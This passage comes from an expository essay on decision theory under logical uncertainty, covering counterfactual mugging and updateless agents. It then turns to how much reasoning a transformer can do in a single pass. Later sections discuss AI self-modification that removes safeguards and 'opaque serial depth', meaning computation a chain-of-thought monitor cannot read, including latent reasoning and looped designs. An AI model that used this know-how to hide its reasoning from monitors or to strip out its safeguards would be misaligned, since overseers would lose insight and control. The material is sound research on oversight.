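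More ordinary situations have the same structure. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states his honest credence *p* that it is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of $0.50 per draw. If she never shows a card, Bob's credence stays at 0.5 and she loses only $0.25 per draw. Alice can therefore keep her high cards secret only if she also hides her low ones. Garrabrant points out that poker is full of such choices.

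The argument against paying is that the agent knows the digit is even and could not have been otherwise. To pay, the agent would have to disregard this knowledge and give weight to a logically impossible world. The reasoning for paying also seems to apply to a predictor that asks for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4, and hardly anyone would pay in that case.

Another objection is that the problem is not well defined. When the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if it were even. It can't just run the agent's program, because the program would calculate the actual digit, which is odd. Nesov suggests that the predictor finds the part of the program that reports whether the digit is even, replaces its output with "even" and runs the rest. A commenter on Nesov's post asks how anyone could do the same for "1 is odd", and objects that there is no objective answer to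 what the agent would have done. The result depends on the predictor's code, and an agent that knew this code could rewrite itself to get the result it wanted. Nesov grants that the replacement would be hard for a fact like "1 is odd", because it affects far more of a mind than a distant digit does, but maintains that the idea still applies.

A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a version that avoids this difficulty. If the agent doesn't check the digit, the predictor can run the agent's program, tell it falsely that the digit is even and see whether it pays, so the question has a definite answer. This test also gives the agent a more ordinary reason to pay, because an agent that is told the digit is even may be inside the test, and the digit may well be odd. So the case for paying seems strongest for digits that the agent cannot check, and weakest for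 facts as basic as 2 + 2 = 4.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski returns to the dispute and argues that we should judge a way of deciding by how well agents that use it do on average when we put them in a problem. By that standard, paying is better. But he allows that an agent may care only about the real world, whichever world that turns out to be. For such an agent, learning the digit helps settle what it values, so it may refuse to pay without being inconsistent. Demski admits that this proposal is unfinished.

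### Which early beliefs to keep

An agent can be updateless about a coin toss by going back to its prior, the credences it had before it saw any evidence. Demski considers the need for a prior a real drawback of UDT, because someone has to decide which mathematical truths the prior should already contain. A logical inductor doesn't supply a suitable prior.

Garrabrant illustrates the problem with a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and the predictor does not. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also receives a bonus of up to 100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would take the 5 if the bit were 0. An agent that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 receives 5 or 110, for an average of 57.5. But an agent that uses what it knows takes the 10 when the bit is 0, because it then gains nothing from the prediction.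 It therefore takes the 10 in both cases and receives no bonus, for an average of 10.

An agent with an ordinary prior could return to the credences it had before it learned the bit and choose the better policy. A logical inductor has nothing comparable to undo, because its prices change for reasons that aren't recorded as observations. Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem: thin logical priors* that traders calculate privately and bet on the results. The price for a digit of pi therefore moves from about one half to nearly 0 or 1 without any step at which the agent "learned the digit". The market also provides no sensible way to determine what its prices would have been if the calculation had come out differently.

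In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes a simple way around this. The agent stops the inductor on an early day and uses that day's prices to choose a policy, which maps the prices of a much later day to an action. With some exploration among policies, the agent learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. It also pays in the mugging if the digit is too hard to calculate by the early day.

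Choosing the day is difficult. An earlier day makes the agent updateless about more digits, but it also bases the choice of policy on a market that has hardly begun to learn. A logical inductor's prices can be arbitrary on any finite number of days. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on which day to choose. When a reader asked whether an even earlier state of the market could choose the day, he replied that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about.

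The method also fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an act of exploration. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the sentence "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and avoids a bridge that it could have crossed safely. According to Demski, using an earlier day only delays this.

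Benson-Tilsen describes the properties of a better starting point, called a thin logical prior. It should be possible to compute and should include good estimates of what different policies lead to. The agent should also be able to use any calculation it carries out later. But computing the prior more precisely must not add new logical facts, because the agent would then start to neglect worlds it previously cared about, and its earlier and later selves would want different things. Facts built in at the start don't create this conflict. An agent that has always known that 2 + 2 = 4 will refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on that fact, and every earlier version of the agent would have wanted it to refuse.

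A designer could instead fix a small set of beliefs once and let them determine which programs the agent runs from then on. Benson-Tilsen replies that such an agent is stable only in a trivial sense, since we can say only that it does whatever seemed best at one moment. For ordinary uncertainty, the standard way to include the given information and nothing more is to choose the probabilities with maximum entropy (the most spread-out ones that fit the information). Nobody has found the equivalent for logical information. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the right prior may depend partly on human judgement.

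One attempt at the 2013 workshop was to build a theory at random, adding one axiom at a time and checking only for contradictions with short proofs. It failed because the process can reach a point where both an axiom and its negation lead to a short contradiction, so neither can be added.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) suggest that an agent is not always stuck with poor early beliefs. They change the mugging so that the predictor uses a coin of unknown bias and first shows the agent several practice tosses. Heads now costs the agent $10 and tails can win it $100. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same practice tosses, then under UDT the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay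 regardless of which ones it saw.

The agent therefore behaves as if it had updated on the practice tosses exactly when the predictor takes them into account. An updateless agent that treated calculations the same way could use their results in most situations, which would limit the damage from a bad prior. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent's beliefs change through thinking.

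### When an agent has no reason to modify itself

*Understanding Trust* is mainly about whether an agent would want to change its own way of deciding. Its motivation is AI safety, since safeguards in an AI system are of little use if the system has a reason to remove them. Demski and colleagues study two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy in one step. UDT 1.0 chooses only an action for the current situation, but evaluates it with the prior. In symbols, in situation *o* it picks the action *a* that maximizes

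*E*(*u* | the agent does *a* in *o*),

where *u* is utility and *E* is the expected value according to the prior.

A UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on what it does and not on how it comes to do it. This follows almost immediately, because any policy that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that plans every response in advance never has to trust its own later reasoning.

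UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent will twice choose between a green and a red button, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If its credence that it presses green on the other occasion is *g*, and this doesn't depend on its present choice, green is worth 10*g* and red is worth 5(1 − *g*). When *g* is below one third it presses red, although green both times would be better. Such an agent would gain by modifying itself. The main theorem therefore needs assumptions that exclude this, among others:

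- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response in exactly one other situation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a response is worth the same as merely appearing to modify oneself and giving that response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects its own calculation of the best pair of actions, one for each situation, to do at least as well as the best specific pair.
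- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the response it would choose in the other situation by itself is also part of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this leads to.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action:

1. By fairness, the self-modification is worth the same as a specific pair of ordinary actions, so it is worth no more than the best such pair.
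2. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action now combined with whatever response the agent's joint calculation selects.
3. By action coordination, that response is the one UDT 1.0 would select in the other situation.
4. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent already expects to give that response, so adding it as a condition changes nothing.

The self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. Since an exact tie is possible, the theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification.

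The need for logical omniscience comes mainly from the faith assumption. Suppose the better response in the other situation is worth 6, the alternative is worth 4, and the agent thinks it has a 10% chance of miscalculating and picking the wrong one. Leaving the choice open is then worth 5.8, so the agent would gain 0.2 by forcing the better response. A logically omniscient agent would have no such doubt. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They recognize that the assumption comes close to requiring the agent to predict its own choices, which they wanted to avoid. An agent that could predict its choices would also face the division by 0 that arises for options it is certain to reject.

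### A draft that replaces omniscience with shrinking errors

An unsigned web draft from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong about its own calculation. (Demski and colleagues use "tiling" to mean that an agent's properties persist because the agent does not want to change them.) If the agent's expectation is at most ε below the best pair's value (ε is 0.2 in the example), the same proof shows that no self-modification beats the best ordinary action by more than ε. Errors in the coordination and self-knowledge assumptions add to this limit in the same way.

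The draft then places the agent in a long series of rounds and has it learn as a BRIA does, by testing hypotheses about which pair of actions pays best. If εₜ is the shortfall in round *t*, the draft derives that

(ε₁ + … + ε_T) / *T* tends to 0 as *T* grows.

The agent's average gain from self-modification therefore also tends to 0. This result is weaker than the original conclusion, which covers every choice. An error of 1 in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the formula, but the agent might strongly prefer to modify itself in each of those rounds.

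The draft replaces omniscience with accurate learning about a limited set of sentences, those about the agent's rewards, its choices and which options are better than others. It also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation doesn't change its probabilities for its choice in another. Without this assumption, the agent can pick a worse action. Suppose one action yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's response in another situation, and a second action yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better whichever response the agent gives. But if the agent expects the unfavourable response when it takes the first action and the favourable one when it takes the second, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the second.

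It offers two ways to drop that assumption. The agent can accept a result that covers only situations where the action it actually takes is best whatever the response elsewhere, but it may then miss the best policy. Or the agent can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking fraction of rounds. The agent never has to try an irreversible self-modification, because fairness implies that an ordinary pair of actions has the same value.

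The second option assumes that each pair of actions has a stable average reward, whether the agent takes it deliberately or to explore. This assumption fails in Garrabrant's example, where the agent is rewarded for being predictable. Exploration also takes many rounds, so the draft accepts that an agent that decides only once cannot use this option. The draft leaves open what happens when a modified successor runs its own logical inductor, since predecessor and successor would then assign different prices to the same choice.

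## Whether a maximal computational depth can be specified for an AI system

In the theories described so far, a theorist stipulates how far an agent can reason: ten applications of modus ponens, for example, or two case splits. An engineer who builds an AI system starts from different facts, such as how many layers a network has, how long it may run and how fast the hardware is. If these facts yielded an index *k*, the engineer could say that the system knows whatever lies within *k* steps of reasoning. Three separate limits could each pass for the system's maximal depth:

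- **The depth of one pass** is the serial depth of the computation that produces a single piece of output. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.
- **The depth of a whole run** is the serial depth of everything between the question and the final answer, including notes, tools and other agents.
- **The knowledge index** is the largest *k* for which the system knows everything within *k* units of reasoning from some given premises.

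An engineer can bound the depth of a pass by studying the design and the depth of a run by setting budgets, but neither bound determines the knowledge index.

### Counting the steps in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer lets every token draw on information about earlier tokens, which is called attention, and then processes each token separately. The last layer's output is used to produce the next token, which is added to the text, and the longer text goes through the stack again. Each trip through the stack is called a forward pass. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one pass. They therefore write down partial results and read them back, and these written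 steps are called the chain of thought.

Within a pass, information moves only upward, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. But a layer is a vague unit, since an attention layer does far more than one that only multiplies numbers by fixed weights. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore treat the network as a circuit made of simple gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a fixed function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the depth of a network that computes *f* is

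Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*.

The number of gates in *C* must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters in the network. Without this condition, an enormous lookup table with the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Adding up a list takes several steps because each gate adds only two numbers. A list of *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds of addition, rounded up, so eight numbers take three rounds. For example, a network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds up the products (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output unit also multiplies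 four numbers by weights and adds up the products, which takes 3 steps. The network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do the same calculation for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest has about 1 billion parameters, 26 layers and a context window of 32,768 tokens.

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| Looking up the input token | 19 |
| 22 layers that look back over 512 tokens, at 169 steps each | 3,718 |
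| 4 layers that look back over the whole text, at 181 steps each | 724 |
| Final scaling and scoring of possible next tokens | 29 |
| Total | 4,490 |

Of the 169 steps in a typical layer, 124 add up lists of numbers. Adding up a longer list takes few extra steps, so doubling the length of the text would add only 8 steps to the total. The depth bounds for the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters are 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662 steps. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

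These figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their hand-calculated bounds, which took hours to check. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses about as many parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48, which accounts for about half of the difference.

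### Which intermediate results count as readable

A model's opaque serial depth is the longest serial computation it can do without passing through an intermediate result that someone has marked as readable. If every token counts as readable, a transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass on the longest text it can handle. Other designs can do much more serial computation between readable results. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *W* the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and *C* the number of reasoning steps before the answer.

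| Design | What can carry unread results onward | Growth of opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer with written reasoning | Nothing beyond one pass | *L*(log *T* + log *W*) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state that goes from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *W* |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | The top layer's numbers, which go back in at the bottom instead of a token | *LC*(log *T* + log *W*) |
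| Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft repeatedly | Nothing beyond one pass, if each draft counts as readable | The depth of one pass |
| Model with a lasting memory of internal numbers | The memory | No bound in terms of *L*, *T* and *W* |

If a model of Gemma 3 1B's depth took 1,000 latent reasoning steps, its opaque serial depth would be about 4.5 million instead of 4,490.

Much therefore depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate result alone. The second is whether training pushed that result to resemble human writing, with any other training pressure weak by comparison.

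*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the criterion about training into a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. Under this rule, a result counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, if it contains only tokens that got their meaning that way, and if nobody has since altered the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. Ordinary later training doesn't change whether a result counts as readable, even if the model's written reasoning turns into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that requires only the model's design and training plan.

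The two groups disagree about whether a model's reasoning is readable when it feeds back a weighted blend of possible next tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as readable because it still consists of tokens and the training is the same. Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque because the model never met such blends when it learned from human text. For a model that reasons in 1,000 such steps, the computational depth is that of a single pass if the blends count as readable, and 1,000 times as much if they count as opaque.

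Sheffield and colleagues also use different gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they allow up to 10^26 gates. One gate can then replace several, and their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954. Both 1,954 and 4,490 are valid bounds for the same network, so a depth means little without its unit, just as an index of inference steps means little without the list of rules. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

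Even with the unit fixed, depth can be a poor guide to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model, gets 12,200 steps of depth from a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters and can't do any interesting reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and think a company could reasonably ask for an exception.

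Computational depth grows slowly in ordinary transformers. In open models, it has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. Under a standard rule for efficient training, that number grows as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as the eighth root of compute. Compute for the leading models has been rising about fivefold a year, which would increase depth by about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double it every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning, however, could multiply depth by thousands at once.

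### Loops and shared storage

A looped transformer sends the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running the whole stack four times multiplies the depth of a pass by four. A designer can apparently cap the depth by capping the number of loops, though this can fail if the model stores its intermediate values in a particular way.

A transformer stores the values each layer computes for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later ones. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the values stored at that same layer, which were computed from the output of the layers below. Reading stored values therefore never carries a result from a higher layer back to a lower one.

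Suppose a looped model runs eight loops per token but has room to store the values from only four, so loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored. On the next token, loop 1 reads the values that loop 5 computed for the previous token. Later loops build on the result, and loop 5 stores new values for the following token to read. Each token therefore adds about four loops to the longest chain of loops that depend on one another. After 1,000 tokens the chain is about 4,000 loops long, although no token went through more than eight. The written tokens could be meaningless filler, since the chain runs entirely through the stored values. Sheffield and colleagues agree that in such a design, opaque serial depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

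News reports in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the model's "computation graph" is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. Such a figure limits how much reasoning Astra can do without writing it down only if it covers a whole answer and not just one token.

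### What a shallow pass cannot do

A limit on computational depth rules out methods more easily than it rules out answers, because a different method may reach the same answer in fewer sequential steps. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and a prompt lists 1,000 shuffles of the cups. Tracking the ball through every shuffle takes 1,000 sequential steps. But any two neighbouring shuffles can be combined into one. A circuit can combine all 500 pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. After 10 rounds, a single shuffle remains, which takes the ball from its starting position to its final one. A million shuffles would take 20 rounds.

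The same trick works for composing any functions small enough to write out as tables, so the number of steps a person would take is a bad estimate of the depth a network needs. Still, the number of rounds grows with the number of shuffles. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle arbitrarily long lists of shuffles in one pass.

Other problems seem to have no comparable shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. A program can find the best plan in polynomial time, but according to widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the problem's size cannot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning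 in a single pass.

The suggestion is reasonable, but the mathematics describes what happens as problems grow without bound. It doesn't give a size at which a particular network must fail, and a network of depth 4,490 might plan perfectly well in every situation that fits in its prompt. Limits that don't depend on a conjecture tend to be much weaker. For example, because each gate has at most two inputs, a result at depth *D* can depend on at most 2^*D* numbers. A circuit of depth 10 therefore can't check a list of 1,025 numbers for an error, but at depth 4,490 this limit rules out nothing of practical interest.

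### Measured reasoning without written steps

Researchers can also directly test how much a model works out before it writes anything, by telling it to answer at once and comparing its success with how long people need for the same tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra completes half the time between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly every task in the test set. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra did much better on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of entries that each point to the next.

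The UK's AI Security Institute discusses its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

If OpenAI's statement about depth is right, the rise in this figure from 6 to 40 is larger than any likely rise in depth. Better text prediction by the underlying model may explain part of the rise. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architecture changes also helped. draganover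 (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity.

Training can lower a network's perplexity without adding layers, so two networks of the same depth can differ greatly in what they work out in one pass. A bound on depth does not capture this difference. The time a person needs to solve a problem also does not measure the number of serial steps a model needs. If a problem takes a student 40 minutes, a model may solve it by recognizing its type, or by trying in parallel many approaches that the student would try one at a time.

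### The depth of a whole run

A transformer can overcome the limit set by its fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes *T* intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can, provided the list of numbers representing each token gets slightly longer as the input grows. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate, and later passes read the outputs they need. In the cups example, the model only has to write down the ball's position after each shuffle.

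The theorem says that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It does show that the architecture no longer sets the limit. What remains is how long the system may keep going. Suppose it writes *n* tokens one after another, each pass has depth at most *D*, and its tools run for *t* seconds at *r* steps per second. Counting a processor's operation as one step, the longest chain in the run has at most

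*nD* + *rt*

steps. If Gemma 3 1B filled its whole context with its own writing, *nD* would be about 147 million. A processor that performs 3 billion operations a second passes that figure in a twentieth of a second. A budget for tokens therefore hardly limits the depth of a run if the system can execute code. In the digit bet, a model could write a short program for the ten-billionth digit of pi and leave the billions of steps to the computer.

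Sheffield and colleagues exclude such a computer from the AI system when they measure opaque serial depth. They also count a whole run as no deeper than one pass if the model keeps only written notes, replaces a long text with a written summary, or exchanges written messages with other agents. These choices suit their purpose of estimating how much reasoning a monitor can't read, but not the question of what the system may come to know, because the system can use a digit it got from a program just as well as one it calculated itself.

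Agents working at the same time make the computation wider, but in a fixed period their longest chain is no longer than one agent could produce at the same speed. They can also take over from one another when a text gets too long for a single agent. Suppose a team has 10 days to write a long proof, and each agent writes 100 tokens a second. The longest chain then has at most 86.4 million passes, however many agents take part. This limit comes from the deadline and the speed of the hardware, and the depth of a single pass doesn't help predict whether the agents will finish.

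To specify a maximal depth for a run, a designer has to set token, time and tool budgets for the whole system. A cap on each agent fails if an agent can start another one, and a cap on each run fails if the system saves its results and continues the next day. Similarly, a reasoner limited to one case split per question can go further by storing its answers.

Depth also does not account for the number of agents. A group of agents that exchange internal numbers instead of text could do far more unread computation than one deep recurrent model, without a longer chain of sequential steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the most arithmetic that one model or a group of models can do without passing information through readable text.

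### From depth to a knowledge index

Suppose a system counts as knowing a sentence if it gives the right answer in one pass. One might try to calculate *k* by dividing the depth of a pass by the depth of one inference. For *k* to fall between 0 and unlimited, the steps must start from a fixed list of premises, such as the facts in a prompt. If they started from everything the system knows, *k* would be either 0 or unlimited, by the chain argument.

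Even with fixed premises, a shallow network's knowledge can include a sentence that is many proof steps from those premises. A model can answer that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, despite the enormous length of its proof, because the training text contains the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude tables that list every possible input, because they would be exponentially large. A table of a million theorems is small by comparison, and finding an entry by its number takes a depth of about 20. The mathematicians who proved the theorems did the deep computation earlier, outside the network. No limit on depth can therefore guarantee that a system's knowledge stays within *k* steps.

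A network can also carry out a long derivation with little depth. The chain from *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀₀ takes 999 applications of modus ponens. But "*p*₁ implies *p*₂" and "*p*₂ implies *p*₃" combine into "*p*₁ implies *p*₃", and a circuit can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, as with the shuffles. After 10 rounds it has "*p*₁ implies *p*₁₀₀₀", and one use of modus ponens then gives *p*₁₀₀₀. The index is 999 if we count applications of modus ponens and 11 if we count rounds.

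The inference also fails in the other direction, because a deep network can miss a trivial consequence. A network could solve difficult planning problems but answer "no" whenever a prompt states *p* and "*p* implies *q*" and asks whether *q* is true. Its depth would be large by any definition, since no shallow circuit computes its plans, but its index for those premises would be 0. A bound like 4,490 is even less informative, because it is the same for every setting of the weights, including the random weights a network has before training.

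Depth gives a network room for successive rounds of inference. Suppose a knowledge base contains 1,000 rules of the form "if *a* and *b*, then *c*". A circuit can apply all the rules at once in a single round, which takes 1 step to check all the pairs of conditions and 10 steps to collect the results. A depth of 4,490 has room for 408 rounds. A network designed for the purpose could therefore have an index of 408, counted in rounds, but a trained network will not necessarily use its depth this way.

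Theorists also expect one limit to apply to every design. Drawing every conclusion from rules like these, round after round, is P-complete, so a shallow circuit for it would yield shallow circuits for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which they think is impossible. If they are right, then for large enough knowledge bases, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must miss some conclusions in a single pass. These conclusions don't require any case splits, so the pass does not fully reach even belief level 0. This is probably the most that can be inferred from architecture alone, and it doesn't identify which conclusions a given model will miss.

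An engineer could instead try to measure the index. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen conclusions, each five steps from its premises, the engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate at that distance is below 0.1%. But an index of 5 requires that the model never fails within five steps, and no sample can establish that. The time horizons reported for Astra are even less like an index, because they mark the point where a model fails half the time. The result may also change with the wording of the question, as it did when Dragonevskiy gave small models the same statements in two formats. Asking the model for its own index doesn't solve the problem, because an agent doesn't necessarily know its own depth.

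A designer who needs a definite index can build it into a component. For example, Schwering's LIMBO computes exactly what follows from a set of premises at a chosen belief level. An AI system could pass its premises to such a reasoner and repeat the answers. The chosen level would then be a minimum for the whole system, as long as the language model translated the premises correctly and didn't override the reasoner's answers. It would not be a maximum, because the language model would still have everything it had learned in training.
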